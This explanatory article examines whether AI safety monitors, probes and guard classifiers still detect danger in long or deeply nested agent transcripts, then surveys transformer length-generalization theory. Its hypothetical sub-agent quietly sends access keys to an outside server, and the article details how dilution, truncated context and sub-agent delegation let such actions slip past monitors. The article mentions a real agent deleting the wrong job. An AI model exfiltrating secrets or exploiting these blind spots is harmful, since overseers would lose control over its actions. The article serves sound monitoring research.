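# Do learned safety checkers work on inputs longer or more deeply nested than their training data?

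## What a safety checker reads, and what "longer" and "deeper" mean

A learned safety checker is a model trained to detect signs of danger in text or in another model's internal activations. AI companies put these checkers between users and language models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also use them to monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, open a file or query a database. A session's transcript consists of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results.

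Language models process text as tokens, which are mostly a little shorter than a word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but the benchmarks for monitoring these agents rarely include a transcript above 100,000. The gap is even wider for small checkers, because developers train and evaluate them almost exclusively on short text (Chen, Wu and Hu, *LongGuard*, 2026). A good benchmark score is therefore evidence of how a checker performs on short inputs, and its performance on long ones has to be tested separately.

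In a hypothetical coding session of 600,000 tokens (about 1,500 pages), a developer asks an agent to find out why a deployment keeps failing. The agent reads files, runs tests and hands the configuration check to a sub-agent, a second instance of a model with its own instructions. The sub-agent reads a settings file that shows where the access keys are stored, then writes and runs a short script. One command in the script sends the keys to an outside server. That command is about 60 tokens long, and the rest of the session is ordinary work.

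### Three kinds of checker

A guard classifier is a small language model fine-tuned to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) builds on a 0.8-billion-parameter model and reads a short policy, the user's prompt and the response, in that order. The policy defines safe and unsafe responses in a paragraph and lists 27 categories. A response that refuses at first and then helps anyway counts as unsafe. The earlier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which screens prompts, writes its verdict as a short label. Version 2.0 instead computes a score directly from the model's internal state, so it can update the verdict at every token of the response.

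An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the internal state of the model it monitors, rather than the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several built at Google DeepMind. One of the paper's example prompts is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", which asks how to slip commands into a database. As Gemini processes the prompt, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The probe receives the hidden states from a single layer near the middle. In the simplest design, it gives each token a score, and a pooling rule, such as a mean or a maximum, combines the scores into one verdict. Gemini computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

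The third kind, the LLM monitor, is a general language model prompted to judge an agent's transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads fixed instructions, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor, and removes the tool results because they could contain hostile instructions from outside. For the session above, this monitor would read the developer's request and a long list of bare commands.

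Other monitors review finished transcripts and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use these monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic test them on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how well the whole process works.

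### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

The miss rate is the share of dangerous inputs that a checker passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

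Many checkers output a score, and an operator sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare such checkers without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every dangerous input scores higher than every harmless one. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage by agents, evaluates its monitors with AUROC.

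AUROC can fail to show that a checker does worse on long inputs. Suppose every long transcript, dangerous or not, scores two points lower than a similar short one. The ranking among long transcripts doesn't change, so neither does their AUROC. But if the operator chose the threshold on short transcripts, the checker now misses more of the dangerous long ones. Showing that a checker "still works" on long inputs therefore also requires the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

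### How a transformer reads its input

Almost all guard classifiers and LLM monitors are transformers, and probes read a transformer's internal state. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. The layer computes a relevance score for each token it can use, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted average. In most language models, each token can take in information only from earlier tokens. This is why *HaloGuard 2.0* gets a verdict on every partial response from a single pass. It is also why a guard classifier's verdict on a whole input usually comes from the last token, the only one that can draw on the entire input.

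The weights add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. If k dangerous tokens each score a points above n harmless ones, the dangerous tokens together receive a weight of k·eᵃ / (k·eᵃ + n). For the 60-token command to receive half of the last token's attention in a transcript of 6,000 tokens, its lead must be about 4.6 points. In the session of 600,000 tokens, the lead must be about 9.2 points. The mechanism allows a lead that large, but training on short text does little to teach a model to produce one.

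Attention scores alone don't depend on word order, so transformers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the input. A model learns to use the positions that occur in its training data. Far beyond those positions, the encoding produces values or combinations that the layers did not encounter in training.

A model also applies the same number of layers to every input. A model with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of processing whether it reads a sentence or a novel, which may be too few for a problem with many steps that must happen one after another. A monitor that writes out its reasoning gets extra rounds, unlike a probe or a guard classifier that answers at once, because each token it writes goes through all the layers.

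### Four ways for an input to be too long

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. When a transcript exceeds the window, the model can't read all of it, and the surrounding software determines what happens. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and most of its other current models. Anthropic's interface rejects longer inputs with an error and offers to summarise the earlier parts of a conversation, but a summary could easily omit a 60-token command. Other software cuts the text without a warning. Simon Willison reports in *20 posts tagged “long-context”* that he sent about 63,000 tokens of code to a model advertised as accepting a million, and it described only the last file. A default setting had cut the input to 2,048 tokens, about 3% of what he sent. A safety checker whose input was cut this way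 would still return a confident verdict.

Inputs that overflow the monitor's window can also be missing from the statistics. In *Telling FIBS*, 228 steps of one agent's work needed a prompt longer than the monitor's window of 262,144 tokens, so the monitor never received them and they have no score. All of them came from honest episodes, so no attack was missed this way in that test, but an AUROC computed over the remaining steps does not account for the unscored ones.

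An input can fit in the context window and still reach positions on which the base model never trained. For example, *TuringLLM* (2026) trained its model on inputs of 4,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 128,000. It then extended the positional encoding and ran the model at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens without further training, so the model was extrapolating at every position past 128,000.

Even a disclosed training length may not show how much practice a model had at connecting distant passages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports training on sequences of a million tokens, but its developers found almost no mathematical documents above 64,000 tokens, and no web pages or German texts for the 256,000-token group. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training in stages up to 262,000 tokens, with attention blocked between separate documents in the same sequence,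 so the model could practice connecting distant passages only within individual long documents. Its developers included some of these, along with synthetic tasks made by inserting questions and answers into a long document, but most of the training tokens in these stages came from their general data mixture.

Outsiders usually don't know how long the training inputs were for the leading commercial models. Anthropic, for example, publishes each Claude model's context window size and warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, but it doesn't publish training lengths. The window size limits how much input the service accepts, but doesn't show how much of that range the model was trained on. So if a monitor built on such a model starts to miss attacks at 800,000 tokens, nobody outside the company can establish whether the input was longer than those in the model's training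 data.

A checker's training range can differ from that of the model beneath it. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. They then tested them on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and on long attacks built in a similar way. All of these fit in Gemini's context window, but the probe has to pool many more hidden states than it did in training, using a rule it learned over a few thousand tokens on nearly a million.

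In the last case, the dangerous passage is a tiny share of the input, which need not be unusually long. Chen and colleagues define this share as the number of words in the dangerous passage divided by the number of words in the input, and they call the effect of shrinking it dilution. Most experiments add harmless material, or padding, so length and dilution rise together. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues build two versions of each long input. One surrounds the dangerous passage with neutral Wikipedia text, and the other fills the same length with copies of the dangerous passage. If a guard classifier fails on the first and succeeds on the second, length alone did not cause the failure.

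### Three kinds of depth

An input can become more deeply nested without becoming longer. Nesting depth is the largest number of brackets open at once. The strings (()()) and ((())) both have six characters, but the first has a depth of two and the second a depth of three. Agents' transcripts contain a lot of nesting, since a tool call may include a script as an argument, and the script may assemble another command from pieces. Anthropic instructs its monitor to judge the assembled command in such cases, so the monitor has to work out what the inner layers produce.

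Dependency depth is the length of the longest chain of tool calls in which each call needs the result of the one before. It concerns the order of calls rather than nesting. Three hundred unrelated file reads have a dependency depth of one. In an incident that Anthropic recounts, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The depth is only two, but whether the deletion looks harmless or reckless depends on where the name came from. The sub-agent that stole the access keys is hard to judge for the same reason. Its final call only runs a file, so a checker can see the harm only if it connects that call with the earlier one that wrote the file.

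Agents also hand tasks to sub-agents, which can hand them on again. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives a default limit of three layers below the main agent, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, for another agent system, gives five. Delegation changes which text a checker receives. In Anthropic's system, a sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation. Only its final message returns to the main conversation, and the software stores its transcript in a separate file. A checker that reads only the main conversation therefore cannot find the command that sent the keys away if a sub-agent ran it, however well the checker handles long inputs.

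A checker that reads only the sub-agent's file has the opposite problem. The main agent's instruction appears where a user's request would, so anything the sub-agent was told to do looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its monitor twice, when the main agent delegates the task and when the result comes back. The second check covers the sub-agent's full list of actions.

### Which cases the 600,000-token session falls under

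The answer depends on both the checker and the session. The table assumes that the checker receives the whole record, including the sub-agent's file, as one input.

| Case | Does the session fall under it? |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the context window | Yes for a window of 200,000 or 262,144 tokens, no for one of a million |
| Reaches untrained positions | Yes for a model trained up to 128,000 tokens, usually unknown for a leading commercial model |
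| Longer than the checker's labelled examples | Yes for a probe or guard classifier trained on short prompts; not applicable to a monitor that works from instructions alone |
| Dangerous part is a tiny share | Yes: 60 tokens in 600,000, or 0.01% |
| Structures inside structures | Mildly: a command inside a script inside a tool call |
| Chain of dependent calls | Yes, a short one: read the settings, write the script, run it |
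| Handed to a sub-agent | Yes, one layer down |

If a checker misses the command, the miss alone does not identify the cause, but giving the checker a smaller piece of the text rules out some explanations. Suppose it reads only the sub-agent's transcript, and that transcript is 30,000 tokens long. This fits most current context windows and is within the training length of all three open models above, so the first two explanations can be ruled out. However, the command is still only 0.2% of the text, which is in the lowest range of shares that Chen and colleagues examined, and the checker no longer sees the developer's original request.

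## Length generalization: which tasks transformers still solve beyond their training length

A transformer length-generalizes on a task if it performs the task correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers test this by training a model on inputs of length up to N and measuring its accuracy on longer ones. Strictly, the model should be correct at every length above N, but no experiment can check them all, so results always take a form like "trained up to 50, still correct at 150".

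A model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily do a given task on inputs that long. Its window size is the same for every task, but its length generalization varies. The same architecture, trained the same way, can solve one task at eight times its training length and fail another just beyond its training length.

Most of this research uses artificial tasks on strings of symbols, because the right answer is known at every length and the tasks are simple enough to prove things about. Two tasks on strings of 0s and 1s recur throughout this section. In ANY, the model decides whether the string contains at least one 1, and in PARITY, it decides whether the number of 1s is odd.

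### Why longer inputs break a model

One cause is the untrained positions described in the previous section. The simplest positional encoding has a separate learned vector for each position, which the model adds to the vector of the token at that position. If the longest training input has 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 still holds its random starting values. The model adds those values to the 51st token's vector, so the relevance scores that attention computes from the sum are partly noise. Some of the attention weight then goes to the wrong tokens, and later layers receive the resulting mixture. Encodings based on the distance between two tokens have the same weakness at distances that training never covered.

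Experimenters can prevent failures caused by untrained position vectors. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) start each short training input at a random position within a longer range, so that all the position vectors get trained. Transformers still fail on some tasks, because several rules can fit the short data and the model may learn one that is wrong for long inputs.

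In an early study, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on PARITY with strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on strings of 3 to 40. Accuracy was nearly perfect within the training range and poor beyond it, and a model with 64 billion parameters did little better than one with 244 million. They then fixed every string at 30 bits, so that no position was new, and varied only the number of 1s, with 10 to 20 in training and 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% for counts in the training data and no better than guessing for the others.

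In the same study, models with the same architecture, the same training data and roughly the same loss on short strings differed widely on long ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Selecting models by their score on short strings is therefore risky, because that score was not enough to tell which rule a model had learned.

### ANY and PARITY by hand

The string 00101100 has three 1s, so the answer to ANY is yes and the answer to PARITY is odd. To solve ANY, it's enough to count the 1s and answer yes if there is at least one.

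At least two rules solve PARITY on all 256 strings of eight bits. Rule A reads the string from left to right, starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Rule B counts the 1s and looks up the count in a table that lists 0 as even, 1 as odd, and so on up to 8.

The same rule for ANY works on 256-bit strings. If the only 1 is at position 200, the count is one and the answer is yes. For PARITY, if a 256-bit string has 131 ones, Rule A switches 131 times and correctly ends at "odd". Rule B has no entry for 131, so its output is whatever the layers happen to produce for a count that was not in the training data.

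Anil and colleagues think their models learned something like rule B. Attention can count all the 1s in parallel, whereas rule A takes 131 steps in sequence and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A third way is to combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes eight rounds for 256 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that transformers can recognize any pattern a finite-state machine can, including PARITY, up to a chosen length, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of that length. The paper adds that such tasks are hard to train on, so training may not find a solution even when one exists.

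### C-RASP, a programming language built on counting

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, to predict which tasks would generalize to longer inputs. In their restricted version, RASP-L, each line compiles into at most one layer, and there are no loops. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to length-generalize if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program for the task exists, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

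Transformers trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100, and those trained on sequences of 60 or more were almost perfect at 150. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists sorting, finding the most frequent element and copying strings without repeated tokens as other tasks where transformers generalize to longer inputs. They do not generalize on addition, PARITY or copying strings with repeated tokens.

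RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task lay outside it. C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, is precise enough for such proofs and has become the standard formalism for this kind of question, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at every position i of the input. It can move information between positions in only one way, which is to count:

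C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true

Here B is any true-or-false value that the program has already computed, such as "the token at j is a 1". The program can add, subtract and compare counts, and can combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not". Its answer is the final true-or-false value at the last position. Programs for ANY and for MAJORITY, which asks whether at least half of the bits are 1s, are very short:

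- ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1
- zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0
- ANY(i) = ones(i) ≥ 1
- MAJORITY(i) = ones(i) ≥ zeros(i)

None of these lines depends on the length of the string. A transformer can count by attending equally to every token so far, which gives the fraction of those tokens for which B is true. Comparing two of these fractions gives the same result as comparing the two counts.

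PARITY has no C-RASP program. C-RASP has no operation for remainders, and a program can list only finitely many odd counts ("ones = 1 or ones = 3 or ones = 5"). Huang and colleagues prove that PARITY still has no program even if programs can also use periodic and local positional information. Periodic information includes whether position i is even. Local information includes whether position j is just before position i, which lets a program count the places where an a comes directly before a b.

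Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner, which works as follows:

1. For a window of n tokens, it considers all transformers that reproduce the task exactly on every input of length up to n/2.
2. Among these it picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly. The penalty for complexity grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the parameters, and the amount of position-based attention between distant tokens.
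3. It repeats this for larger and larger n.

If the task has a C-RASP program, with or without periodic and local information, then for all large enough n, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n, although it only had to fit inputs up to length n/2. This happens because the complexity penalty stays bounded, which leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that input's length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. For transformers without positional encoding, the guarantee covers tasks with a program in plain C-RASP.

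Real training, by contrast, uses only a sample of the inputs and does not search for the simplest solution. The theorem also leaves open how large n has to be, and it does not cover the rotary encodings that many current language models use. Huang and colleagues therefore tested its predictions on ordinary small transformers, trained on lengths up to 50 and evaluated on lengths 101 to 150. They used 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks from earlier work. The models generalized on the 13 that have a program with periodic and local information and failed on the rest. Results on eight algorithmic tasks split the same way.

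One of the tasks transformers fail at beyond their training length looks surprisingly easy. Given a string of a's, b's and a filler symbol e, the model must say whether the last symbol other than e is a b, which amounts to reporting the latest value of a setting. A C-RASP program can count the a's and b's, but it can't tell which came last.

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not cover copying strings with repeats or adding long numbers, for a different reason. They show that for the tasks it does cover, the information about the first half of an input needed to process the second half fits into a number of bits proportional to log N. That is enough to store a few counts, but not the text itself.

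### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on the training length that the theorem of Huang and colleagues leaves open. They ask how large N must be so that two transformers that agree on all inputs up to N also agree, approximately, on all longer ones. If one of the two is the correct solution and the other is the trained model, agreement means that the trained model generalizes. For transformers with a single layer, a sufficient N is of the order of

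max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε² )

In this formula, p is the number of bits of numerical precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back local positional information reaches, and ε is the allowed error.

This bound is too large to use in planning a training run, since the factor |Σ|⁶ alone is 10³⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But it is an upper limit, and real models may need far less. The bound is more useful for showing the direction of each effect. It rises with larger weights, a longer positional period, a larger vocabulary and a smaller permitted error. In experiments on one- and two-layer models, the error levelled off as test inputs grew longer, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

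The proof constructs, for any long input, a short input that the transformer processes in nearly the same way. In a one-layer model, the output depends mostly on the proportions of the different tokens that receive attention, so the short input only has to reproduce those proportions. A model that is right on all short inputs is therefore nearly right on the long one. If only the average error on short inputs is small, long inputs must also resemble short ones in composition. Izzo and colleagues give a counterexample in which short inputs use one half of the vocabulary and long inputs use the other half, so no training length is enough.

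*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general bound of this kind can be computed for deeper models. No algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that always suffices, even if the programs nest counts only two levels deep. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any two programs agree on all strings. This is impossible because C-RASP programs can encode polynomial equations in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades that no general method can decide whether those equations have a solution.

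This result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, a bound still exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and Yang and colleagues show that it can't be improved in the worst case. For example, the number in the rule "at least 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 bits to write down. But the right answer for every string shorter than a million symbols is no, so a learner trained only on those strings can't distinguish the rule from "always answer no".

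If strings contain at most k 1s, a C-RASP program can solve PARITY (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd) by listing all the odd counts up to k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize on this limited version of PARITY, but in experiments they don't, even at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the number of training examples needed. It proves that a number exponential in the size of the program is enough, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential. The program for limited PARITY grows with k, so the guarantee may require exponentially many examples in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k 1s only has to store the number k, so its size grows with log k and a number of examples polynomial in k is enough. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized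 much better on this counting task than on limited PARITY. Because the guarantee is an upper bound, it is consistent with the failure on limited PARITY but doesn't prove that the failure had to happen.

### Seven theories tested on the same tasks

C-RASP is one of several conflicting theories about what transformers can do. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven of them predict for 19 tasks, then trained transformers on those tasks. The table gives each theory's predictions for MAJORITY and PARITY, and how many of its predictions matched the length-generalization results.

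| Theory | How it models a transformer | MAJORITY | PARITY | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out a single earlier position | Hard | Hard | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Hard | Hard | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with added gates that take weighted votes | Easy | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count | Easy | Hard | 13 of 16 |
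| MPC | Many small computers exchanging messages in a few rounds | Easy | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | A short summary of the earlier text plus a few retrieved tokens | Hard | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Training struggles if changing one bit often changes the answer | Easy | Hard | 5 of 6 |

Sensitivity makes fewer predictions because it covers only functions of bits. C-RASP scores highest among the theories that make a prediction for every task, but always answering "hard" would also score 10, because transformers failed to generalize on 10 of the 16 tasks. Altabaa and colleagues found that "hard" predictions were generally much more reliable than "easy" ones.

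The length-generalization experiment used a total of 8,192 training examples, of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32, and test inputs of sizes up to 256. For most tasks, size means the number of symbols. Each task was tried with 27 configurations, which combined three model sizes, from two to eight layers, with nine ways of handling position, including no position encoding. Each configuration was trained five times from different random starting points, or seeds. Accuracy was rescaled so that always giving the best single answer scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%. A model had to reach 90% on this scale at every size tested, which means 95% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task.

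A task counted as solved if any one of the 135 trained models did this. Success by this generous standard shows that training can find a solution that generalizes, but not that a developer who trains one model should expect to get it.

Transformers generalized to size 256 on ALL, which asks whether every bit is a 1, and also on ANY and MAJORITY. In the test for ANY, half of the strings contain no 1, and at size 256 most of the others contain exactly one. The models had to detect that single 1 among 256 bits after training on strings of at most 32. Their success on MAJORITY contradicts theories in which attention can only pick out individual positions, because the task requires information from the whole string.

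In a separate experiment by Altabaa and colleagues, four-layer models failed to learn PARITY even when the training and test inputs were the same size. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, the five models were right on only 49.7% to 59.1% of the examples they had trained on. There are only 256 possible eight-bit strings, so each one appeared hundreds of times. The LaMDA models in the 2022 study did learn PARITY on short strings, but they were large and pretrained, while these were small and trained from scratch. A model can therefore fail at PARITY either because it never learns the task or because it learns a rule that works only within the training range.

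Altabaa and colleagues think the Sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining why models fail to learn PARITY. Changing any bit of a string changes its parity, and earlier work linked this property to solutions that are hard to find through training. Several other theories also predict that PARITY is hard, but because a transformer can't represent the solution, which wouldn't explain why it fails to fit 256 short strings. Models did learn the parity of two fixed positions and generalized to longer strings, although in the same-size experiment at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size from 64 upward.

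Lookup tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and reports the symbol right after it. At least one seed generalized to length 256 in 5 of the 27 configurations. C-RASP predicts failure on this task because it cannot direct attention based on a token's content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a related family of lookup tasks requires an exponentially large C-RASP program, although a single attention head of modest width can solve them.

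However, this success is little evidence that transformers can find symbols far away. The strings use only four symbols, so the previous occurrence of a symbol is on average four positions back and almost never more than 32. The lookup therefore nearly always stays within distances that occurred in training.

Chaining lookups was much harder. Even when training and test inputs were the same size, the models solved two chained lookups only at size 8 and never solved three. They also failed to generalize on binary addition and on deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

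In another task, the model reads a list of links and decides whether a particular link is on it. Small transformers failed to learn this when training gave them only the final answer. They succeeded at nearly every size once the question came before the list and every link had its own label, and one configuration then generalized to 256. The architecture could do the task, so the first failure came from the training setup. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

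None of the positional encodings worked on every task. Encodings based on the distance between tokens succeeded on the single lookup described above. Fixed sinusoidal encodings succeeded when the model had to report the symbol at a given position among the first 20. On one of the bracket tasks, the model generalized only without any positional encoding. A developer who chooses an encoding because it generalizes well on one task can't assume it will do so on another.

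### Pretrained language models, with and without reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 of the 19 tasks to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task, showed three solved examples and asked for the answer without written reasoning. A task counted as solved if at least one model reached the 90% threshold at size 128.

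The models passed on only two tasks, ALL and the search for a link in a list. Both amount to checking whether a particular item is present. The models failed on MAJORITY and on reporting the symbol at a given position, which the small transformers had learned. Answering "hard" for every task would have been right on 15 of the 17, while C-RASP, the best of the seven theories, was right on 12.

These failures show that certain tasks get harder as they get larger when the model has to answer immediately, even well within its training range. They are not strictly failures of length generalization, because a prompt with 128 symbols is far shorter than the texts such models train on.

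With reasoning set to medium effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, including PARITY, up to size 128. Apart from bracket tasks, the exceptions were binary addition and a task that combines the bits at three given positions. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers, depending on the format, ran out of tokens and counted as wrong. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and was the only model tested this way, so the result is a minimum for what current models can do with reasoning.

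Reasoning helps because a model that writes down its running result can follow rule A for PARITY, one switch at a time. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that prompts with worked examples greatly improved accuracy on long problems, but fine-tuning on worked solutions did not. On inputs longer than those in training, the fine-tuned models made mistakes even in the first few steps. With one combination of prompting and fine-tuning, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant. Even at a constant error rate of 1% per step, though, a model would get through 131 steps without a mistake only about 27% of the time.

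Written steps also make the input longer, since the model has to read its own notes. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a systematic search. The models failed once their notes passed a certain length, which was longer for larger models. Models of the same small size that regularly replaced their notes with a short summary solved very hard puzzles.

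## Nesting depth: brackets, nested data and chains of tool calls

The tasks in the previous section get harder as the input gets longer, but nesting can make an input harder without making it longer. Researchers study nesting mainly with bracket strings, because they can vary the depth while keeping the length fixed.

The language Dyck-k consists of all correctly nested strings made from k types of bracket. A string belongs to Dyck-k if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a Dyck-k string, the closing bracket of the same type and another Dyck-k string, in that order. For example, "([()])" belongs to Dyck-2 and "([)]" does not.

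Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be built from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-state machine and then replacing or deleting symbols. JSON, the bracketed text format that agents usually use for tool calls, is context-free.

### Checking brackets with a stack

A stack is a list in which a program adds and removes items only at one end, the top. To check a bracket string, the program reads it from left to right and adds every opening bracket to the stack. At every closing bracket, it removes the top item and compares the two types. It accepts the string if the types match every time and the stack is empty at the end. For "([()])" this goes as follows:

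| Symbol | What the program does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ( | Adds it | ( |
| [ | Adds it | ( [ |
| ( | Adds it | ( [ ( |
| ) | Removes "(", which matches | ( [ |
| ] | Removes "[", which matches | ( |
| ) | Removes "(", which matches | Empty |

The program accepts the string. The stack held at most three brackets, so the nesting depth is three. For "([)]", the stack holds "(" and "[" after two symbols, with "[" on top. The third symbol, ")", doesn't match "[", so the program rejects the string.

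Counting each type of bracket would not catch this error, because the string has one opening and one closing bracket of each type, and each closing bracket comes after its opening bracket.

With only one type of bracket, however, counting is enough. Dyck-1 has a short program in C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section:

- depth(i) = the number of opening brackets up to position i, minus the number of closing ones
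- errors(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i at which depth(j) < 0
- DYCK-1(i) = (depth(i) = 0 and errors(i) = 0)

This program works at every length and every depth. No C-RASP program works for Dyck-2 at every depth, but Altabaa and colleagues prove that one exists for any fixed maximum depth. Limiting the depth makes the task much simpler because only finitely many stacks are possible. With two types of bracket, there are 31 possible stacks up to depth 4 and 2,047 up to depth 10.

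### How many layers nesting needs

A transformer has no stack and applies the same number of layers to every input. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) starts from two impossibility results that Michael Hahn published in 2020. Hahn proved that a transformer with hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one position, can't recognize Dyck-k at unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket. The program above doesn't contradict this, because counting requires attention that averages over many positions.

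Hahn's other result concerns ordinary attention, which averages over its inputs. It assumes that a small change in the numbers inside the network changes the output at most proportionally. If a model averages evenly over n brackets, replacing one of them shifts the average by about 1/n. In a very long string, the output therefore hardly changes, even though one wrong bracket makes the string invalid. Under this assumption, a transformer can't predict Dyck strings perfectly.

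Both results are about unlimited depth. Yao and colleagues prove that transformers can handle Dyck-k up to any chosen depth D and give two ways to do it.

One way to check brackets nested up to D deep uses a network with hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. If one opens and the other closes, the network compares their types. If the types are the same, it marks both brackets as matched, and later layers ignore them. If the types differ, it records an error. In "([()])", the first layer matches the inner round brackets, the second the square brackets and the third the outer round brackets. The fourth layer checks that no bracket is left unmatched. In "([)]", the first layer finds the error, because the nearest bracket to the right of "[" is ")".

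A model with 40 layers could check brackets nested 39 deep by this method. But the other construction needs only two layers for any D. The first layer computes the depth at each position by counting. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which must be closed next. In "([()", for example, the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The current depth is 2 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]".

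Hahn's second result does not apply to the two-layer network, because the network uses layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the numbers in each layer and can turn a very small difference into a large one. Yao and colleagues note that, with some further assumptions, the network also works at unlimited nesting depth. The numerical precision it needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

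The number of layers therefore doesn't strictly limit the nesting depth a model can handle. It limits a model that removes one level of brackets per layer, but not one that computes depths and looks up the correct bracket. The proofs show that both solutions exist, but not which one, if either, a model learns in training.

### Experiments that separate depth from length

*On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) studies small transformers and LSTMs trained on bracket strings. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. At every position, the model had to give the set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all of these sets were right.

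In the length test, the training strings had 2 to 50 brackets and a depth of at most 10. The test strings had the same depth limit but were up to three times as long. The researchers also trained and tested models without a depth limit. The table shows accuracy on Dyck-2.

| Test strings | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2–50 brackets, depth up to 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 52–100 brackets, depth up to 10 | 92.1% | 99.6% |
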